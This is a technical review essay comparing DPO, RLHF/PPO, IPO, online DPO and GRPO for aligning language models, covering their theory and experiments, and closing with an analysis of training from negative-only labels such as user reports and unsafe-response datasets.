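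In one experiment, DPO made models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even though the training was meant only to increase refusals. Each training pair consisted of two responses sampled from the model itself. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts, so most pairs contrasted similar responses, much like "No" and "Never". On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

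To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings along each response, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and compute

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. On subsets of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset, higher scores consistently went with larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, barely predicted these falls.

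Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rates. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term that raises the chosen responses' probability also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. The filter has to discard most of the data, though, because refusal rates fell again when training kept more than 15% of the pairs.

A blunter remedy is to drop the push against rejected responses altogether. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, seem to have done so without intending to. Their loss has two terms, and both involve the rejected response. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the two responses' scores, the published code computes

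$$-\log\big(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\big) - \log \sigma(s_w - s_l) = -s_w.$$

The rejected response cancels, leaving the chosen response's log-probability as the only policy term in $s_w$, so the gradient is that of supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses. The paper reports that, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method matched or beat DPO on a test of preference alignment and preserved more of the models' general ability. If the experiments used the code as printed, the rejected responses contributed nothing to that result.

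### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

The claim that DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers' preferences, the policy network can represent the optimum, the preference pairs cover the responses that matter, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the results depend on which one does.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference are the difference between two responses' scores, so for any three responses, the log-odds of preferring $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$ must sum to zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of any violation of this condition to bound how much worse DPO must predict preferences than an unrestricted predictor would. Cyclic preferences violate the condition, but preferences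 that form a consistent ranking can too. Suppose people prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $A$ to $C$, each 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1 in every case, but given the first two, the model requires the third to be 2, or 88%. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, DPO's best predictions are about 66%, 66% and 80%. A larger network doesn't help, because the restriction comes from representing preferences as differences between scores.

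An explicit reward model has the same restriction. With an unrestricted policy, DPO and RLHF therefore still lead to the same policy when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, but that policy is based on distorted preferences.

DPO's equivalence with RLHF assumes that the policy can represent any reward function. A reward function can assign a separate number to every prompt and response, and a network with a limited number of parameters can't produce every combination of those numbers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that the implicit rewards of such a network are a strict subset of all reward functions, and that the equivalence holds when the policy is a full table with a separate entry for each prompt and response. When the true reward lies outside the subset, DPO finds the policy that best fits the labelled pairs, while RLHF fits the reward with a different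 network and then looks for the policy that scores best on its own samples. There is no reason to expect the same policy from both.

DPO's loss constrains only the relative probabilities of responses that labellers compared. Suppose they compared only A and B in the three-response example. The loss is then lowest when B is 1.63 times as likely as A. The optimum, with probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 for A, B and C, meets this condition. So does a policy that gives 0.99 to C, the worst response, and divides the remaining 0.01 between A and B in the same ratio. DPO's loss is the same for both policies, although the second scores about −2.5 on the shared objective and the optimum scores 0.33. RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, nearly all of which would be C, so the penalty for this drift would be large even if the reward model misjudged C.

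*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives an example in which missing data also causes displacement. The policy class is restricted and the dataset happens to omit two responses. DPO wrongly assigns high rewards to responses outside the dataset and shifts probability to them from the responses it contains. DPO with an added fine-tuning term fails on the same example. The paper proposes χPO, which adds a penalty that rises much faster than the KL divergence when the policy makes a response far more likely than the reference model does.

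*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) assesses the fine-tuning term more favorably. It states that both remedies have guarantees that require the data to cover only the one policy the developer hopes to match. But it argues that they also require knowing how likely each response was under the model that wrote it, which developers often cannot know, for instance when the data come from a proprietary system. Its method avoids this requirement by training several small DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and combining them pessimistically.

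Real training doesn't minimise the DPO loss exactly, so the direction of its updates affects the final policy. Feng and colleagues show that when both responses come from the current policy, as is common, DPO's gradient does not generally point in the direction that most improves the true objective. They instead draw some pairs from two altered versions of the policy, one tilted towards responses with high implicit reward and the other away from them. In experiments that used a reward model in place of human labellers, this reduced the annotation and computing needed for DPO with repeated rounds of data collection by more than 40%.

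Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence also requires a reference model that does not favour rejected responses too strongly. Suppose the reference model makes a rejected response 20 times as likely as the chosen one, a log-ratio of about 3. If the true reward gap is 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy reduces this log-ratio by only 2, so the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases.

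That conclusion seems too strong. RLHF's optimum leaves the rejected response more likely than the chosen one, as they acknowledge, and DPO's loss is minimized by the same policy if the data reflect the true Bradley–Terry probabilities. Their argument does show that neither method guarantees that the chosen response ends up more likely. Their remedy adds a constraint to the objective to encourage or enforce that order, so it changes the goal more than it repairs DPO.

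### IPO and near-certain preferences

Minimising DPO's loss exactly can also do harm when the data are limited. Labellers often judge each pair only once, so every preference in the data appears certain. Under Bradley–Terry, a certain preference requires an infinite reward gap. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and at its exact minimum the rejected response has zero probability, however large $\beta$ is.

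Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a few repeated labels don't solve this. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. They argue that RLHF is less vulnerable because reward models in practice underfit the data, which keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection, though stopping training early helps.

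Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). Instead of log-odds, it maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus the usual KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit: raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. A probability cannot exceed one, so the penalty always counts. The loss for a pair becomes

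$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. The gap between the log-ratios now has a finite target, and overshooting it costs as much as falling short. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that the minimum of DPO's loss on a finite dataset has no such limit.

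With $\tau = 0.1$, the target margin is 5. The log-ratios in the worked case, +2 and −3, differ by 5, and so do −5 and −10, so IPO's loss is zero for both pairs. IPO stops the margin from growing without limit, but both responses can still become less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection, and Razin and colleagues found displacement when they repeated their experiments with IPO.

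### Why the derivation needs a pair

DPO avoids computing $Z(x)$ only because it compares two responses to the same prompt. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same holds when rewards are known. Fitting a policy to the reward of one response requires $Z(x)$, which cancels when the policy is fitted to the difference in reward between two responses.

A thumbs-down on a response therefore isn't enough to set its target log-ratio, even if its reward is known, because the target also depends on how good the other responses are. In the three-response example, C has a reward of −1 and the optimal policy gives it a log-ratio of −1.33. If A and B both had rewards of 1, the right log-ratio for C would be −1.81. If both were as bad as C, it would be 0, meaning the policy should not change.

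This is why DPO can't be applied directly to bad examples alone. Without the chosen response, the loss no longer follows from the Bradley–Terry model. A direct method for such data has to either estimate $Z(x)$ or compare the bad response with something else.

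## Which performs better, and under what conditions

PPO usually beats DPO when both start from the same preference pairs, though often not by much. On some tasks DPO can close most of the gap by training on newly generated and scored responses instead of a fixed set.

An ordinary comparison of PPO and DPO changes three things at once. PPO learns from an explicit reward model, while DPO uses an implicit reward. PPO trains on responses that the current policy has just written, while DPO trains on a fixed set, often written by other models. The methods also need different amounts of tuning and compute, so one may perform worse only because the researchers chose poor settings for it.

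*Online DPO* helps separate the effect of fresh, scored samples from the effect of the loss. The developer samples several responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model or an automatic check, pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one, and applies the usual DPO loss. Comparing this with ordinary *offline* DPO, which uses the same loss, shows what the fresh, scored samples add, and comparing it with GRPO shows how much the loss matters.

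### What the theory predicts

Nika and colleagues analyse a simplified setting in which the true reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ known features of the prompt and response. The policy's log-probabilities are likewise a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. They assume exact optimisation and ask how far each method's policy falls short of the highest achievable reward after training on $n$ preference pairs. The gaps scale as

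$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n},$$

leaving out logarithms, constants that depend on how well the data cover the features, and a term for the reward that the KL penalty costs each method.

Four times as much data halves the RLHF gap and cuts the DPO gap to a quarter. If both dimensions are 100 and $\beta = 0.1$, the formulas give gaps of 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO with 1,000 pairs. Both gaps are 0.1 with 10,000 pairs, and they fall to 0.03 for RLHF and 0.01 for DPO with 100,000. Under these formulas, RLHF does better with little data and DPO with a lot, though the missing constants could move the crossover far from 10,000 pairs.

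This advantage for DPO largely disappears once the developer has to choose $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ shrinks DPO's gap but increases the loss from the KL penalty. The best compromise is a $\beta$ of about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes DPO's gap about the same size. Both methods then improve at the same rate, and RLHF performs better if the reward needs fewer features than the policy.

Nika and colleagues also conclude that RLHF has the smaller gap when there are fewer pairs than dimensions, which they consider the usual case for language models. Their formulas give little support for this. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1, but both formulas exceed 1 when pairs are fewer than dimensions and $\beta$ is at most 1. The DPO result also requires a minimum amount of data.

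The prediction changes if no weighted sum of the reward features matches the true reward. If the best one is off by up to $\epsilon$, the RLHF bound gains a term of $2\epsilon$ that more data can't remove. DPO can shrink its corresponding term by lowering $\beta$ as the amount of data grows, provided the policy class still contains the optimal policy.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, extend this reasoning beyond linear models. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each method by the shared KL-regularised objective. The result depends on which network is too limited:

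| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Either; a tie if both networks can express the same rewards |

When the policy network is too limited but the reward model is not, RLHF can outperform DPO because it searches for the highest-scoring policy the network can represent, whereas DPO searches for the one that best fits the labelled pairs. Shi and colleagues give an example in which online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, remains worse than RLHF even when those samples are chosen as Feng and colleagues proposed. When both networks are limited in the same way, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and offline DPO.

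Experiments on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 tested these predictions, using another GPT-2 model as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when half the policy's layers were frozen, but online DPO won when most of the reward model was frozen instead. These experiments are small, and they deliberately weakened one network at a time, whereas a developer rarely knows which network is weaker.

### How a reward model can help without adding information

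A reward model trained on preference pairs cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling new responses adds none if the same reward model labels them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions RLHF and direct training produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. They then ask why RLHF still tends to perform better.

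In their main experiment, they trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. Offline DPO used human-labelled pairs of summaries. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair. Both versions had the same starting model, loss, settings and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data.

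Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy has to choose each token, so it needs to know how good the response is likely to become after every possible next token. For the KL-regularised objective, the value of a partial response $y_{\le t}$ is

$$q(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

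where the average covers all the ways in which the reference model might finish it. The optimal policy multiplies each next token's reference probability by $e^{q/\beta}$ and rescales.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and an opening word can lead to a good ending, with reward 2, or a bad one, with reward −2. The opening's value is 1.32 if the reference model writes the good ending half the time, but −0.15 if it does so a tenth of the time. The rule for judging finished responses is the same in both cases, but the policy has to learn a different preference for the opening word. DPO has to learn all these values from the preference pairs, whereas RLHF can learn the simpler rule from the pairs and use sampling to work out what it implies for each token.

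Swamy and colleagues compare this with a maze. Seeing that routes reaching the exit beat those that hit a wall is enough to learn which routes are good, but learning the best policy directly requires data that show which way to turn at every point.

Reward models were indeed easier to learn in their experiments. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better than one that summed a policy's token log-probabilities, even when both used the same data and starting network. DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the reference model, did worse still. The ranking was the same when they used each model to pick the best of many sampled summaries.

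They then tried tasks in which judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. For two-word summaries, where there is almost no sequence to plan, online DPO raised offline DPO's win rate by about one percentage point at most. It added nothing when the goal was a high ROUGE-L score, which measures how much a summary overlaps with one that a person wrote. To predict that score, a reward model would in effect have to memorise the human summaries, and a policy that knew them could copy them. Both results fit the explanation, though the second would also occur if the reward model had failed to learn the score.

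Fresh samples may matter for another reason. Swamy and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2024), who rejected several alternatives and concluded that training on the policy's own samples is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that samples labelled by a reward model contain no new human judgements, and they found that almost tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped.

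One of their experiments suggests that the source of the responses also matters. When they replaced the human-labelled pairs with pairs that the starting model had written and GPT-4o had labelled, a round of online DPO from that model only roughly matched offline DPO. Much of the original gap may therefore have arisen because other models wrote the human-labelled responses. But a further round of online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy, still improved the results, so the source of the responses does not seem to explain the whole gap.

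Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the difficulty of learning a policy. They construct a task with two-token responses in which the first token's contribution to the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The reward model can take advantage of this, while DPO has to learn values that depend on all $d$ features. With $n$ training examples, the reward model's error scales as $k \log d / n$ and DPO's as $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model would need about a fourteenth as much data as DPO to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

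This proof shows that an ideal learner can do better with an explicit reward, but not that a practical one will. The $k \log d / n$ rate requires a search over sets of relevant features, which quickly becomes impractical. For an efficient method, Shi and colleagues prove only an error of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. Their lower limit on DPO's error applies once $n$ is around $d^2$ or more, and in that range the efficient method's guarantee is no better than $d/n$. Their experiment is more direct evidence. As they reduced the data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000, the GPT-2 reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward.

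### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues reported the results most favourable to PPO. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for dialogue and safety, and Code Llama with 34 billion for programming. They also tested *iterative DPO*, a slower form of online DPO that generates a full set of new pairs, trains on it, and repeats.

| Test | Fine-tuned model | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
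|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Safety: share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS: introductory programming problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS: competition problems | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContest: harder competition problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO did modestly better than DPO on dialogue. When GPT-4 compared their responses, PPO beat offline DPO 42% of the time and lost 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, it won 36% and lost 28%. Both PPO and iterative DPO reached nearly 100% on safety, but the evaluation model scored PPO's answers as much more helpful.

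The gap between PPO and DPO is much larger on programming tasks. The researchers ran each program on test cases, so both methods learned from nearly perfect feedback, and PPO's advantage cannot have come from a better learned reward. On CodeContest, the model trained with offline DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset wrote meaningless code. On APPS, iterative DPO used the model's own programs. For many problems, none of the five samples was correct, so the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. Many pairs therefore compared a dataset solution with the model's own code, which may have contributed to the poor result.

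PPO's gains also depended on model size. After PPO training, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% solved by the fine-tuned model it started from. PPO brought clear gains at 13 and 34 billion parameters.

Xu and colleagues also show how much PPO's results depend on tuning. With a batch size of 64, their basic version solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the model before PPO training. Rescaling the advantages raised this to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model to 44.4%. Iterative DPO solved 34.2%, so it would have seemed far better than PPO if they had tested only the basic version. On dialogue, the same changes only raised PPO's score from 0.706 to 0.718, and even the basic version beat iterative DPO.

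DPO's results also depend heavily on how the model and data are prepared. In the safety experiment, a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions and then trained with DPO gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Adding a second step, removing pairs in which both responses had the same safety label, raised it to 95.8%, the figure in the table, though discarding pairs of safe responses made the model less helpful.

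Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested a wider range of abilities and found a smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with each method on each of five preference datasets, and evaluated the results on 11 benchmarks. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO. PPO's average score was higher for every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points out of 100, and by 0.7 points overall.

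This average combines gains and losses. PPO beat DPO by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed it by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO's 2.3-point lead on safety came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena 2023, where it scored 79.4 against DPO's 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm, so DPO with good data would have done better than PPO with poor data. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, while the fine-tuned model scored 56.8 before any preference training. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, contained synthetic responses with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness.

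A larger reward model helped less in PPO training than in choosing among finished responses. When Ivison and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 16 responses, one with 70 billion parameters improved the average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for one with 13 billion. When they trained policies with PPO, replacing the smaller reward model with the larger one raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of this gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

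PPO's ability to learn from prompts alone could also help in mathematics. Training with the 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set raised accuracy to 62%, from 46% before preference training. However, adding mathematics and coding prompts did not improve overall performance across the benchmarks.

### Online DPO against GRPO

The 2024 studies mostly compared a method that used fresh samples with one that used a fixed dataset. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues varied how fresh the samples were while keeping the source of the rewards the same. All their runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Rewards for mathematics came from an automatic check of the final answer, and rewards for responses to ordinary user requests came from an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model.

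In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses before training. In online DPO, the latest model generated new responses at every step. In *semi-online* DPO, the model generating the responses was replaced with the latest one only every 5, 10 or 100 updates. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and scores on two tests of instruction following, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

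| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

With the same loss and reward source, online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, scored 5 points higher than offline DPO on Math500 and 23 points higher on AlpacaEval. But the checker or reward model that scored each new response already contained information beyond the initial pairs, so the result does not contradict the argument that resampling adds no information when the reward model has learned only from those pairs.

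Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. Their Math500 scores differed by less than the margin of error, and on Arena-Hard, which one scored higher depended on the judge model. With GPT-4o, GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4, but with an earlier version of GPT-4, online DPO led by 60.1 to 55.0. This makes it hard to attribute GRPO's success in other work to its loss function.

The choice of reward mattered more than the choice between these losses. Online DPO on ordinary user requests alone reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on mathematics alone raised it to 58.7%. Training on both raised it to 57.3% and improved instruction following.

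DPO did not always need completely fresh samples. On Math500, semi-online DPO refreshed every 100 updates did as well as online DPO, scoring 58.9%. With the settings tested, training at the same interval was too unstable for instruction following, so the acceptable delay depends on the task and training setup.

These results seem to conflict with the failure of iterative DPO on programming problems a year earlier. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the samples far more often than once per pass over the data, and took both the correct and incorrect answers from the model itself. They skipped any problem whose samples were all right or all wrong, instead of bringing in a solution from elsewhere. These changes may explain the better result, but the tasks and models also differed, and no experiment here isolates the cause. The study also covers only one starting model, so its near tie may not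 hold for much larger models or for tasks that require long sequences of actions.

### When DPO is the better choice

Offline DPO trains fewer networks than PPO and needs no sampling. Ivison and colleagues describe it as more efficient in computing, speed and engineering effort, and in their results it scored less than a point lower on average. For a small team with good preference pairs and no tested reinforcement learning system, DPO is often worth that loss in quality. The saved effort may do more good if it goes into better data.

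DPO also lets developers reuse existing responses, whichever model wrote them. It is a sensible choice when the reward model is poor, because RLHF can then train the model toward worse responses. Shi and colleagues suggest that this explains why DPO beat PPO in some of the original DPO experiments, which used a relatively weak reward model based on GPT-2 Large.

DPO's advantage in stability is less certain. Offline DPO avoids the feedback loop in which a policy changes its own training data, and an untuned PPO run can make a model much worse. But Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and they adjusted the optimiser to make it more stable. On mathematics, they also found that keeping the reference model fixed made responses more likely to become very short and less accurate, so they updated it along with the model that generated the samples.

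Online DPO requires more computation than offline DPO because it has to generate and score responses throughout training. It still uses less memory than GRPO, because each update needs only two responses per prompt, while GRPO trains on the whole group. However, the developer may have to sample more than two responses to find a useful pair. Semi-online DPO also saves time, because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the latest version of the policy.

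The case for reinforcement learning is strongest when a good reward model or automatic check is available and the developer has enough compute to generate many samples. In tests by Xu and colleagues, PPO beat iterative DPO most clearly on programming problems, where testing a program is much easier than writing a correct one.

Developers' choices partly follow this division. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong open models that used DPO for preference training. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues described DPO as a popular choice for open-ended tasks and GRPO as widely used after its success with models that reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO at scale on problems with checkable answers, but also on open-ended tasks, and other researchers have used iterative DPO to improve reasoning. A training recipe can also combine the two approaches,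 first using DPO to train general preferences from existing pairs and then using reinforcement learning to improve skills that a program can check.

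## What negative-only supervision is and what it can teach

PPO and DPO both need a way to recognise better responses, usually preference pairs or an automatic check. Developers often have only negative examples, such as a file of user complaints or a list of prompts that made the model write something dangerous. In *negative-only supervision*, every human label marks a response as bad. Nobody approves a response, picks the better of two or writes a demonstration.

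Some methods accept such labels. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) treats reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference and derives a method that works even with only one kind of feedback. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, recommend using only negative labels even when positive ones are available, because they consider the positive labels in existing datasets so unreliable that training works better without them. They built distributional dispreference optimisation (D²O) to train on negative labels alone.

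### What counts as negative-only supervision

The rejected response in a preference pair doesn't count as a negative example, because its label only means that someone preferred the other response, and both may be fine. Duan and colleagues report that both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs used to align Meta's Llama 2. Treating every rejected response as bad would train the model to avoid many harmless answers. For their negative examples, Duan and colleagues used the responses labeled unsafe in PKU-SafeRLHF, a Peking University dataset in which annotators had also judged the safety of each response on its own.

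Negative-only supervision also differs from a *penalty-only update*, which lowers the probability of bad responses without directly raising that of good ones, regardless of which labels are available. In mathematics, for example, an automatic check identifies both right and wrong answers. A developer who trains only on the wrong answers still has both kinds of label, and can use the right answers to measure progress, choose settings and decide when to stop.

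*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) treats these cases as equivalent. As evidence for negative feedback, it cites penalty-only experiments in mathematics, D²O, and KTO, which trains on approved responses as well as bad ones. Success in mathematics doesn't show that negative labels are enough when there is no way to identify a good answer.

The "only" in negative-only supervision restricts the labels, so a method can meet the definition and still train on plenty of unlabelled text. D²O contrasts each bad response with the model's own responses, which no person has labelled, although written instructions steer most of them away from harm. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, say that their method needs only negative examples, but they also assume a set of ordinary prompts and responses to preserve the model's other abilities. In their early experiments, this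 set came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions with reference answers, which show the model what a good response looks like, at least for other prompts. Learning from bad examples with no other training data would be a much stronger result.

User reports are a form of negative-only supervision. A report marks a response as bad, but the absence of a report doesn't mean that the response was good. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, 200 of them bad, and users report 20 of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Of the 980 unreported responses, 180 are bad. Treating unreported responses as good would therefore mislabel 18% of them, only slightly better than the 20% error rate from assuming that every response is good.

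Red-team findings, which come from people who deliberately try to make the model misbehave, count as negative-only supervision if the testers record only their successes. If they also record the attacks that the model handled well, the developer has both kinds of label. Failed maths answers don't count, because the checker also identifies correct answers. On a hard problem, every sampled answer may fail, which leaves only negative labels for the time being. But the checker can still identify a correct answer once the model writes one, whereas a file of user reports provides no way to identify good answers.

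The training method also has to use the label. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the text it trains on, even when a warning marks that text as a bad example. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) tested such warnings with insecure code. Models trained on the code with warnings against using it wrote vulnerable code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% without the warnings and 16.7% at baseline.

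### The argument for leaving out positive labels

Duan and colleagues claim that people can identify bad responses more easily than good ones. They also claim that the preferred responses in existing datasets are often harmful, so training on them reinforces harm, and that current models are already good at being helpful, so they need positive examples less. If all this is true, a developer who mainly wants a safer model should keep the negative labels and discard the positive ones.

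Bad responses are probably easier to identify than good ones. Duan and colleagues cite psychological research on people's sensitivity to negative information, and point out that researchers have spent years defining harms such as hate speech and misinformation. A single serious fault is also enough to make a response bad. Yao and colleagues add that negative examples are cheap to collect, because users report them and developers can automate much of the red-teaming, whereas demonstrations of good responses often require paid writers. The saving over preference data is smaller, since choosing the better of two responses doesn't require any writing either.

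Cheng gives a more philosophical reason. Whether one answer is better than another depends on who is asking and why, and qualities such as detail and tone affect each other, so no finite set of comparisons can capture them all. Errors are more independent of each other, so an annotator can check each one without weighing the whole response, and each new prohibition rules out some responses without readmitting others. Cheng argues that with enough prohibitions, any remaining response will be roughly acceptable.

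Cheng's paper contains no experiments, and this last step is doubtful. An empty response contains no malware, fabricated citations or private data, and contradicts no established fact, so it violates none of the prohibitions Cheng gives as examples. Harm is also less clear-cut than factual error, because the same information about a lethal dose can help a nurse and endanger someone else. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples.

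Models may learn the least from the bad responses that people find easiest to identify. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that, during a critical phase of training, an additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. The most effective negative examples were near misses, which sound plausible but are wrong. These are harder for annotators to spot than insults and may require an expert.

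One of Duan and colleagues' own experiments suggests that positive examples can still improve helpfulness. They used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that had already been through instruction tuning and DPO. When they added good responses filtered by GPT-4o to D²O training, the model's helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78. Its harmfulness score, where lower is safer, fell only slightly, from −15.13 to −15.35.

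Yao and colleagues accept a much lower standard. A bad answer to a harmful prompt contains no information about what the right answer would be, so they aim only for harmless output, even if it is nonsense. They argue that developers with few resources should prioritize this because a single harmful answer can destroy the trust built by hundreds of good ones. Nonsense would still be a failure in a product that people rely on for answers.

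### How reliable are the labels?

The evidence that preferred responses are often harmful comes from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and from HH, a set of dialogues that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Duan and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers on the preferred responses. They also used two OpenAI models to compare the responses in each pair, and counted how often the models chose the one people had preferred.

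| Preferred responses | HH | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic according to the Beaver classifier | 33.88% | 8.03% |
| Toxic according to Perspective | 4.04% | 1.58% |
| Win rate with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | 54.00% | 56.00% |
| Win rate with GPT-4 as judge | 34.49% | 47.60% |

These figures follow the paper's appendix table. The paper's opening figure attributes the 54% and 56% to GPT-4, and a later passage swaps the two datasets' toxicity rates. According to Duan and colleagues, the classifiers' results differ because Perspective mainly detects explicit toxicity, while Beaver also detects unethical advice in polite language. The win rates are harder to interpret because the table doesn't report ties.

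The human safety labels are better evidence that a preferred response isn't necessarily safe. In 47.08% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, annotators considered both responses unsafe, so the preferred response was unsafe whichever one they chose. On these pairs, DPO would train the model to favour one unsafe response over another. Only 37.24% of the pairs contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one, and in the remaining 15.68% both were safe.

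Negative labels aren't necessarily more reliable than positive ones. Duan and colleagues also cite low agreement between annotators and evidence of mislabelled pairs, but an annotator who picks the wrong response in a pair mislabels both the preferred and the rejected response.

The comparison is also uneven because "preferred" is a relative label, while the "unsafe" label that Duan and colleagues used for their negatives is absolute. PKU-SafeRLHF has absolute labels for safe responses too, so a fairer test would compare "unsafe" with "safe". Much of the apparent advantage of negative labels could come from using absolute labels instead of relative ones.

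A developer with such labels can filter the pairs and keep the preferred response in each one that remains. Removing every pair in which both responses have the same safety label would still leave more than 100,000 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. The same step made DPO much more effective in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment. Noise in the positive labels justifies discarding them all only if filtering is impossible or too expensive.

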